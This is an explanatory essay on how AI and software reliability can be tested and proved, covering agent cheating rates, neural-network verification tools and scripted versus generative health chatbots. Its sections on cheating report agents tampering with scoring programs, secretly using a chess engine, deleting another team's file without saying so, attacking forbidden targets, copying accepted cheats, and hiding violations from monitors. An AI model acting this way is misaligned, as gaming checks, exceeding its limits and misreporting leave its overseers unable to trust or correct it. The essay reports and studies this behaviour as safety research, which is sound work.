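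Regulators have accepted that learned components need their own rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out a method called learning assurance in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in 2024. A developer has to describe the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, and give evidence that performance extends to new data. The paper covers systems that assist a person or work alongside one. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed AI rules for aviation. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has been developing a process standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which starts with models that the developer trains beforehand and then freezes. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap similarly distinguished AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn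 in service.

This method suits a camera system that looks for runways, because the developer can list the relevant weather, light and approach angles and gather images of each. To claim an error rate below one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 independent approaches without an error. Thirty thousand frames from a few videos would not be enough, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. As with ordinary software, this kind of testing cannot establish an error rate of one in a billion, so the rest of the aircraft has to tolerate the model's mistakes. For a chatbot that accepts any text, the developer can list only a small fraction of the relevant conditions.

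### Ordinary software is a low bar

Few companies develop software the way the aviation industry does. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Falcon, a program that monitors computers for attacks. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

CrowdStrike published its account of the cause that August. The update contained new detection rules, which could examine up to 21 pieces of information, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. Four earlier sets of rules had worked since March because each accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon never read it. One of the new rules required checking the 21st item, which made Falcon read past the end of the list. Because that part of Falcon ran inside the Windows kernel, the whole machine crashed.

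CrowdStrike had tested this feature, but its tests also accepted any value for the 21st item. The program that checked new rules before release was written for 21 items and approved the file. The company then sent it to all customers at once. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again at every restart, so staff had to delete the file by hand. Either a proof covering every possible rule, like those for the 123 open-source libraries, or an ordinary bounds check before the read would have prevented this fault.

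The months of trouble-free use before the outage were not strong evidence of reliability. Every machine had processed the same few sets of rules, so each day of use on each computer was not an independent trial. The 8.5 million crashes were likewise a single fault repeated on identical software.

Security flaws are common too. The CVE list, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, gained about 40,000 entries in 2024. Attackers are known to have used only a small share of them. The count shows how many flaws earlier testing had missed, but it can rise without software getting worse because it measures how many flaws people have found and reported.

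### How often models break rules

Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, publishes a record of its safety tests called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures how often agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks, cheat on ordinary work. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) says cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

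The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. If runs were independent, the formula for a clean record would also give the chance of at least one run with cheating in a longer series.

| Model | Runs with cheating | At least one case in 10 runs | At least one case in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% | 98% |
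| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The differences between models are large enough to matter when choosing one, but the individual figures are less certain than they look. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval that Faisal reports as 1.2% to 7.8%. Across that interval, the chance of at least one case in 100 runs would range from 70% to almost 100%.

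An average also doesn't show which scenarios the cheating happens in. A model that cheated in 20% of runs of one scenario, and never in the other 24, would average 0.8%. In 100 runs spread at random over all 25, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once. If a company instead ran one randomly chosen scenario 100 times, there would be a 96% chance of no cheating and a 4% chance of about 20 cases. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, but repeats provide little information about scenarios Gray Swan didn't write. By the rule of three, a model with a perfect score on 25 scenarios could still have trouble in up to about 12% of others like them.

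The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it examined tried to cheat. In the tests, a model has to break into a simulated computer system without going outside a defined target. Some models searched the internet for solutions or attacked the machine that ran the test. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability.

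AISI presents its rates as lower bounds because it searched the records with another language model, which misses some cases. Such misses weaken the most promising feature of testing software agents, the ability to run thousands of trials cheaply. Suppose a company finds no violation in 30,000 runs. The rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 10,000 for violations that its monitor would detect. If the monitor catches 80% of violations, the bound for all of them is one in 8,000. If a model hides some violations so well that the monitor never catches them, the 30,000 runs give no bound on those.

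Measured rates of cheating by AI models can vary widely with the method used. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 22 models on 23 hacking exercises, in which 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating. An earlier NIST review found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a well-known set of such exercises. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of apparent successes and the second is a share of all logs. NIST also warns that its numbers show what its checking tool detected and should not be read as claims about any model's behaviour.

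### Attackers and changed conditions

All these rates are averages over a particular mix of situations. They matter much less when an attacker is looking for the situations where the system fails. The 32-bit version of the insulin pump's faulty check accepted a dangerous request in only one of 859 million combinations. Random testing would almost certainly have missed it, but an attacker who had read the code could have sent such a request on the first attempt.

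Attacks on learned models take more trial and error, but each attempt takes little effort. In a public competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026, attacks succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers do better because they learn from failed attempts and reuse what works. The rate also depends on the attacker. Of the 4,508 participants that Gray Swan counts, only 1,179 succeeded at all.

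Even without an attacker, a failure rate measured with one prompt can be badly wrong for another that most people would consider equivalent. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Minh Hoang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to play chess against a strong program to test "your ability". A chess engine was available on the same computer, and the model secretly used it in all 20 games. When Minh Hoang replaced "your ability" with "your own reasoning", the model used the engine in one game out of ten. With some other wordings it did not use the engine in any of ten games, though that is still compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. He argues that the original wording was ambiguous and that the model may not have knowingly broken a rule. A reader objected that a person who relies on such a system needs to know beforehand which wording will work.

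Switching to a new version of a model also changes the conditions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than two predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI simulated the attacks and switched off the filters meant to block them. A customer who relied on the older models' rates would have underestimated the newer model's tendency to attempt such attacks.

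The assumption of independence can fail too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so in 94% of cases after seeing a cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A low cheating rate among isolated agents is therefore weak evidence of how often they would cheat in a team. Because one case makes the next more likely, a company running such a team might see long periods without violations and then many at once.

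### Finding and repairing a fault

After the 2024 outage, CrowdStrike's engineers could reproduce the crash by loading the faulty file on a test machine. They used the crash record to find the instruction that read a missing 21st item. They corrected the number of items, added a check before the read, and could test both changes with the same file. Code that did not depend on the changed lines worked as before.

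Ordinary debugging is often harder than this, because some faults appear only when two parts of a program run in a particular order, and a repair in one place can break something elsewhere. But engineers can inspect every step the program takes, and a correct repair removes the fault for every input that could trigger it. If the developer has kept DO-178C's links between requirements, code and tests, engineers can also use them to find which tests to repeat.

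To replay a language model's mistake exactly, an engineer needs everything that produced it, including responses from outside tools. A customer who uses the model over the internet rarely has all of that. Even an exact replay does not reveal a faulty line of code. The agent that deleted another team's file did so because of calculations involving a vast number of parameters, most of which also contribute to its useful work.

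A model's own account of what went wrong is unreliable. In AISI's tests, models' answers did not consistently acknowledge cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning models wrote while working often did not mention the cheating either. In some cases, the reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action anyway.

Developers therefore tend to repair models indirectly, by changing the instructions or training further. Kouremetis found that a detailed list of prohibited actions, with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, lowered the average cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, the rate rose in four of the 22 models, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test system. Vaid found that labelling a cheat as rejected did not stop most agents from copying it. Agents that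 had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record. Of these agents, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one.

Further training can correct the cause of a failure, but it alters parameters that the model uses for everything else. Bensalem and colleagues note that making a network more resistant to small changes in its input can reduce its accuracy. After retraining, the developer has to repeat the old tests as well as the new one, because clean results for the previous version don't bound the failure rate of the current one. A developer can also block a known bad action without retraining, using ordinary code outside the model, and engineers can find and fix faults in that code in the usual way.

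## Proving properties of a neural network

After training, a neural network is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and comparisons. It therefore either meets or violates any precise requirement on its inputs and outputs, and software can sometimes prove which. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its developers built a table and a set of neural networks for the same job, so the two can be compared.

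### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu measures the position and motion of a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and gives one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is necessary. The others are a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right. The developers first worked out advisories for a large grid of situations and stored them in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that this table needed more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern because certified aircraft computers have limited memory.

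The developers therefore trained neural networks as a possible replacement. Seven variables describe a situation. One is the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and another is the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which the developers divided into nine values. They trained a separate network for each combination of these two variables, which makes 45 networks. Each network takes the other five variables as inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It has 300 units in six layers and scores every advisory, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. With about 13,000 parameters per network, all 45 fit into less than 3 megabytes.

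The network is smaller than the table but harder to check. A computer can go through a table entry by entry and confirm, for example, that no entry for an intruder straight ahead reads "clear of conflict". A network computes scores for every point in a continuous range, and good scores at the grid points don't guarantee good scores between them. If each of the five inputs is a 32-bit number, there are about 10⁴⁸ combinations, too many to check one by one.

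Earlier certification work on collision avoidance included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If that many independent encounters produced no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about one in 500,000. The simulations could still miss a small region of inputs where a network gives dangerous advice.

### A network with two units

Each unit in these networks multiplies its inputs by weights, then adds the results and a constant to get a total, z. It outputs max(0, z), which means it outputs z if z is positive (the unit is "on") and 0 otherwise (the unit is "off"). For any fixed set of "on" units, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, so the network divides its possible inputs into regions, each with its own formula.

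Suppose a tiny network proposes an insulin dose from x, the amount by which a patient's glucose reading exceeds the target. The reading can be anywhere from 5 below the target to 10 above it. The network has two units, a and b:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 4)

dose = a − b

If x is below 0, both units are off and the dose is 0. From 0 to 4, only a is on and the dose equals x. Above 4, both are on and the dose is x − (x − 4), or 4. The dose therefore never exceeds 4, but a network with 300 units has too many regions to list by hand. Suppose an engineer wants software to prove that the dose never exceeds 5.

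The simplest method, interval bounds, follows the smallest and largest possible values through the network. Since x lies between −5 and 10, a lies between 0 and 10 and b between 0 and 6. The dose, a − b, therefore lies between 0 − 6 = −6 and 10 − 0 = 10. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because the method treats a and b as independent when both depend on the same x. A dose of 10 would require both a = 10, which happens only at x = 10, and b = 0, which happens only when x is at most 4. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods of this family can make "stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations", though it adds that they work well in practice.

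Linear bounds are written in terms of x. Over this range, a is never above the straight line ⅔(x + 5), and b is never below ⅔(x − 4). Subtracting the second line from the first cancels x and shows that the dose is at most ⅔ × 9, or 6. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line for b, and the software searches for the slope that gives the lowest bound on the dose. Here that bound is 6, which is still slightly too high.

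The software then splits the problem into two cases. If b is off, x is at most 4, so a and the dose are also at most 4. If b is on, x is above 4, so a must be on too and the dose is exactly 4. The requirement holds in both cases, which completes the proof. The software doesn't have to check the case where a is off and b is on, because x can't be below 0 and above 4 at once.

A network with 300 units, each either on or off, has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. A practical tool has to rule out nearly all of them without checking each one.

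### Ten properties of ACAS Xu

Reluplex, a program Katz and colleagues wrote in 2017, searches for a counterexample, such as an input with the intruder straight ahead for which "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex lets a unit's output temporarily differ from max(0, z) and corrects such errors as it searches. It splits a unit into an on case and an off case only after correcting it five times. Often it needed to split only about 10% of the units. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property is proved.

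| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | all proved | 8 hours and 3.5 hours |
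| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | unfinished | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | refuted | 11 hours |

Reluplex proved three more properties, each for a single network, in about 50, 28 and 5.5 hours. It also solved eight simpler questions in at most 93 seconds each. The best of five general-purpose solvers solved three of those eight, with a limit of four hours per question.

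The 35 refutations did not each lead to a repair, because the behaviour they exposed was later judged acceptable and the property had been stricter than necessary. Katz and colleagues explain that the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. If that advisory was a turn, "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away.

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory. Proving that two aircraft never collide would also require a model of how they move and respond to a series of advisories.

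### Nine years of faster tools

Researchers now compare verifiers in an annual competition. For each problem, a tool has a set time to prove a property of a network or produce a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools each solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, including the five that Reluplex could not finish, and took at most 116 seconds on any problem. One of the three, PyRAT, proved the first property in the table for each of the 45 networks in under three seconds. The same property took an average of 2.7 hours per network in 2017. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement.

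The winner in both 2025 and 2026 was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with case splitting. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track in 2025, by the counts in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and 3,164 of 3,373 in 2026. The shares are 95% and 94%, but the 2026 competition had more types of problem, so the small drop doesn't mean that the tool got worse. Its 2026 results varied widely between types:

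| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
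| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The sentence classifiers make up almost a third of the problems and are among the smallest networks. Without them, the winner's share falls to 91%. The people who propose the problems also choose how hard they are. For the vision transformers, for example, they left out images that a simple method could handle.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved every problem about it. Some of those problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, multiply quantities that both depend on the input, so they don't divide into linear regions and their bounds are harder to keep tight.

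Most of the image problems concern local robustness. The tool has to prove that the network's answer for one picture stays the same if every colour value changes by up to a small amount, often 1/255 of the full range. The proof covers far more pictures than anyone could test, but they all look almost identical to the original, and it guarantees nothing about other photographs. The two vision transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and proving robustness does not make them more accurate.

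Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. One network in the 2026 competition classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was both correct and robust to changes of 2/255 for 66.0%. For a network with the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

Some of the problems are closer to the proof about the insulin pump. In a set called cersyve, a network marks which states of a control system it treats as safe. The tool has to prove that the marked states form an invariant, meaning that, across the whole range of states, every marked state obeys the safety rule and the system's next step leads to another marked state. The best tools solved all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. The systems had between two and six state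 variables, and the results depend on the model of how each system moves.

The general problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network, but no known method finds one, or shows that none exists, in polynomial time for every network. One set of problems in the competition illustrates this with logic puzzles converted into networks, where a counterexample is a solution to the puzzle. Several tools solved all 100 puzzles. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so it can't be used to predict how long a tool will need for a particular network.

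### Wrong proofs and rounding errors

Most neural network verifiers report that a property holds without producing a proof that a small checker could examine, so anyone relying on the result must trust the whole verifier. In 2026 the competition's organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. They name checkable proofs as a long-term goal.

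For now, the competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. This could be a real advance, but ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. False claims would also be hard to catch on this set, because its creators had removed most of the images for which they could find a counterexample.

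The tool NNV sometimes uses a method with only probabilistic guarantees. In the 2025 results, it reported that 190 of 200 properties of the CIFAR-100 classifiers held. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's answers were wrong.

Rounding causes a different kind of error. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the network runs in arithmetic that rounds after each step. In 2020 Jia and Rinard exploited this difference to find inputs that fooled networks even though a verifier had certified that no such inputs existed. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic for speed. It monitored the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result.

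In 2025 the competition's organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one computer but not on another. The 2026 rules require each counterexample to satisfy the input conditions exactly, and the organisers run it in one fixed software environment. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the result of a borderline case can still depend on the details of the arithmetic. Some tools, such as PyRAT on ordinary processors, account for rounding in their bounds. Engineers can also prove a property with a margin larger than any possible rounding error.

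### What blocks proofs about large language models

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, while large language models have billions or more. The gap is even wider for transformers. The vision transformer problems were limited to networks with two or three layers and replaced one standard operation with a simpler one, yet the winner left 77 of the 200 problems unsolved. Bounds tend to loosen with every layer, and a large language model has dozens of layers. It also runs once for each token it generates, with its earlier tokens as part of the input.

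One way around the size problem is to analyse the probabilities a network produces instead of its interior. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt has some property. It builds a tree of possible responses, token by token, and tracks how much probability remains unexplored. Suppose the property is that a response does not reveal a certain password. If responses with a total probability of 0.70 are known to be safe and others totalling 0.05 are known to reveal the password, the remaining 0.25 is undetermined. The probability of a safe response must then lie between 0.70 and 0.95, and further exploration narrows the range.

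In tests on five models and three safety tasks, BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling-based method did, and it ran the models fewer times. Its bounds account for every possible response to a single prompt, so a reworded prompt needs a new calculation. Wadhwa and colleagues offer statistical certificates for a whole population of prompts, which are distributional evidence. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025), like BEAVER, applies formal methods to what models write.

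Verification also requires a formal property to prove, and a faster verifier would not supply one. An engineer can write "the intruder is directly ahead" as inequalities on a few numbers, but nobody has a comparable definition of a harmful answer that covers every possible conversation, because whether an answer is harmful depends on meaning and context.

One of the sentence classifiers in the competition is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Researchers took a sentence, generated variations with the same meaning, and used a separate language model to turn each one into a point with 30 coordinates. They then drew the smallest box around those points, and the verifier had to prove only that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere inside it. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the coordinates. Another sentence with the same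 meaning may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

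## Tasks that cannot be written down as a specification

Conventional software, like a neural network, cannot be proved correct on a task that nobody can formally define. A hand-written program that judged whether an answer was harmful would be much easier to inspect than a language model, but proving its judgments correct would still require a formal definition of harm.

Before conventional software can guarantee a task, three things have to be in place:

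1. Everything the rule depends on reaches the program in a form it can read reliably.
2. Somebody has defined success, or the outcome to prevent, in terms of those inputs.
3. There is a known procedure that meets the definition with the time and memory available.

Sorting a list of numbers meets all three conditions. The program can read the numbers, and the definition of a correct output has two parts: each number is at least as large as the one before it, and the output contains exactly the numbers in the input. Without the second part, a program that turned 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1 would count as correct. Standard methods sort a million numbers with about 20 million comparisons, which takes a computer well under a second.

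The shortest delivery route is just as easy to define, but it can be hard to find. A van can visit 20 stops in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need 77 years to check them all. Better methods handle 20 stops easily and often many more, but none is known to be fast for every large set of stops. For some well-defined tasks, such as deciding whether any given program will ever finish, no procedure can exist.

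| Task | How much software can guarantee | What it can guarantee | What it cannot guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a list | Whole task | The same items, in order | – |
| Payroll | Whole task | Correct pay for the recorded hours, rates and tax rules | That the recorded hours are true |
| Access control | Whole task | No file opens without a valid credential | That the credential's owner is the one using it |
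| Train signalling | Whole task | No signal admits a train to a section of track that reads as occupied | That the detectors and brakes work |
| Planning a delivery route | Part | The route visits every stop | That it is always the shortest |
| Screening DNA orders | Part | The machine makes only approved sequences | That approved sequences are harmless |
| Translation | Part | Every figure in the original appears in the translation | That the meaning is the same |
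| Marking an essay | Part | The essay is within the word limit | That the mark reflects the quality of the argument |
| Recognising a pedestrian in a photograph | Nothing useful | The program answers within a fixed time | That the answer is right |
| Deciding whether advice is harmful | Nothing useful | No reply contains a word on a list | That the reply will do no harm |

"Whole task" means everything a program's inputs allow it to do. Payroll software can't detect that somebody left work an hour early, so accounting for that is up to whoever records the hours.

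Railway engineers have turned the presence of a train into an input that a machine can read. On many lines, a small electric current runs through the rails of each section of track. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails, which diverts the current and makes the section read as occupied. If the power fails, the section also reads as occupied, so the signals stop trains. Rust or leaves on the rails can occasionally hide a train, but the signalling rule needs only a yes or no for each section. For the driverless line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998, engineers proved that the safety-critical parts of the control software met their specification.

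A guarantee about part of a task may not cover the part that matters. For example, a program can check that a translation keeps every number, but a translation that drops the "not" from "do not take more than 2 tablets" would pass that check. Advice is even harder to check, because the same sentence about eating less could help one reader and harm another, and a program given only the sentence can't determine which of them is reading it.

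### Defining a pedestrian

*Toward Verified AI*, by Seshia and colleagues, explains the difficulty with perception using the example of a car that brakes automatically. A camera takes pictures of the road, a neural network picks out vehicles and pedestrians, and a controller applies the brakes. To verify the car, an engineer needs a model of the car, a model of its surroundings and a formal property to prove.

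Suppose we want to verify that a neural network reports a pedestrian exactly when there is one in the picture. Everyone knows what a pedestrian is, but the program receives only pixels, so we would have to specify which combinations of pixel values show one. In the car that Seshia and colleagues describe, each picture has 1,000 × 600 pixels with three colour values each, so the number of possible pictures has about 4.3 million digits. The definition would have to include someone in a wheelchair and someone whose legs are visible under a parked van, but exclude a life-sized photograph on the side of a bus. Seshia and colleagues point out that any program for this task has the same difficulty, including one written entirely by hand.

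They suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead. Suppose the car must stop at least 2 metres short of anything in its path. It travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), takes half a second to react and then slows by 7.5 metres per second every second. It covers 7.5 metres before braking and 15 metres while braking, so it can meet the requirement if the network reports every object while it is still at least 24.5 metres away.

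An engineer can prove that a car will stop for obstacles without defining a pedestrian, because the car has to stop for a person and a fallen tree alike. The proof assumes that the network that detects objects never reports one late, and the evidence for that is statistical. The requirement also allows the car to brake hard for a shadow, which could cause a crash behind it.

The model of the surroundings also has to include how people and other vehicles move. If it allows a person to step out 5 metres ahead at any moment, no controller can meet the requirement at this speed, and verification will always fail. The engineer therefore has to assume some limit on what other road users do. Seshia and colleagues recommend using probabilities where engineers can estimate them and worst cases elsewhere. They also recommend identifying which assumptions the proof needs, so that the car can check them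 as it drives.

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that followed a meeting of more than 100 AI safety specialists, discusses turning what a model has learned into verified code. It compares the model to a physicist, who can usually write a program for a rocket steering algorithm they have discovered, but not for the way they recognise their own mother. The physicist worked out the steering algorithm as equations that relate position, speed and thrust, but recognises faces without knowing how.

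This doesn't prove that such a program is impossible. Researchers might one day extract a readable procedure from a network that recognises faces. They could then prove that their program gives the same answers as the network, but to prove those answers right they would need a definition of the mother's face that did not come from the network. Song and colleagues see the restriction as partly useful, since a system that acts only through verified code can use only the knowledge it can express in that code.

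### Scripts and generated answers in the same job

Software can guarantee that a chatbot sends only sentences that people have approved, but it can't guarantee that the chatbot's advice is harmless. The list of approved sentences defines what the chatbot may send, and the program checks each reply against it. Tessa, a chatbot designed to help prevent eating disorders, at first worked this way. Psychologists wrote its replies for a course of eight conversations on topics such as body image and healthy eating. A learned component classified a user's message as positive or negative, but it could only influence which prewritten reply came next.

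*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a trial in which 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder were randomly assigned to the chatbot Tessa or to a waiting list. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen further in the chatbot group by about 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect. The chatbot group's odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder were about twice those of the waiting-list group (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). The trial found no difference in depression or anxiety. Because the comparison group was on a waiting list, the trial can't show whether Tessa worked better than another intervention, such as a good booklet.

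*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reviews Tessa's conversations with 2,409 users, who sent 52,129 messages. Many of the script's approved replies were wrong for the messages they followed. When Tessa asked users to name things they liked about themselves, one wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another user, asked for a small goal for healthy eating, answered "Don't eat", and Tessa praised their hard work.

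The team replaced much of the praise with neutral thanks. Tessa then no longer encouraged the user who planned not to eat, but it still said nothing about the plan. It also couldn't answer most questions. It asked one user to commit to "no fat talk" but couldn't answer when the user asked what that meant. Another user, referring to negative talk about their body, wrote "only hurting myself with these conversations", and Tessa asked whether they had thought of suicide. After many repairs, the team found only a few minor errors in the conversations from March 10, 2020 onward, which contained 26,305 lines of user messages. The team could make the script much better, but only by reading thousands of conversations and anticipating what people might say.

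In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a generative AI feature for answering questions. The feature addressed one of the script's main weaknesses, but it also let Tessa send sentences nobody had approved. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, tried the chatbot in May 2023. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Tessa told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week and advised her to eat fewer calories than she burned. This is ordinary dieting advice, but it can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), which offered Tessa to the public, withdrew it on May 30, less than a day after receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

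NEDA and Cass disagree about who was responsible. NEDA's chief executive said that the association was never told of the change. TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* quotes her as saying that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". The founder of Cass told Michigan Public that the contract covered the feature. Cass and the psychologist who led Tessa's design also disagree about a complaint from October 2022, when Tessa told someone to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Cass says that this reply came from the script, but the psychologist denies that her team wrote it. If Cass is right, a sentence on the approved list was unsuitable.

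The 2021 trial tested only the scripted Tessa, so it provided no evidence about the version with generated answers. Checking every reply against the approved list would have blocked the dieting advice, provided the advice was not on the list. It would also have blocked all the other new answers, which were the purpose of the upgrade.

Woebot, a better-known therapy chatbot, also relied on scripts. It launched in 2017 and guided users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to examine and change unhelpful thoughts. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported that the app would close on June 30 of that year. Aguilar's *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (2025) reported that Woebot's founder blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting regulatory requirements. The closure is therefore poor evidence that scripted therapy doesn't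 work.

*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial the company ran in 2023, before the closure. It randomly assigned 160 adults to use either a scripted Woebot or one with a language model for two weeks. Users of both versions were about equally satisfied. But when Woebot summarised a user's problem and asked whether it had understood, users of the generative version said it had 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the scripted version.

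In the generative version, software kept messages that suggested a risk of self-harm from reaching the language model, redirected users who went off topic, and checked replies for banned words. The team read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave medical advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. Four were undesirable in other ways. One told a user with a hangover that drinking can mean "having a good time and creating memories", and the other three were in Spanish.

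If the replies were independent, the rule of three would put the rate of serious failures below about one in 740. But the replies came from only 81 people. If we apply the rule to people instead, up to 3.7% of users could still encounter such a failure within two weeks. The trial also excluded people who had attempted suicide in the past year, and everyone on the research team worked for Woebot's maker.

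Larger reviews don't show which kind of chatbot helps people more. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, note that few studies have compared the two directly. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of trials with adolescents and young adults, combined 17 comparisons and found that chatbots reduced depression by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Rule-based chatbots had a modest but statistically significant effect. Generative ones may have had a large effect, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Another review, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, found a similar average benefit for depression (0.40) and none for anxiety.

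In the review of younger people, retrieval-based chatbots had the strongest and most reliable effect on depression. These chatbots typically use software to match a user's message to a stored reply. The matching can be flexible, but the replies are fixed, so a developer could still guarantee that every sentence had been approved. The comparison is between different trials with different participants, so it is only a hint that this design is better. Developers also continue to use simpler scripts. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a rule-based chatbot that organisations in both countries have offered to the public.

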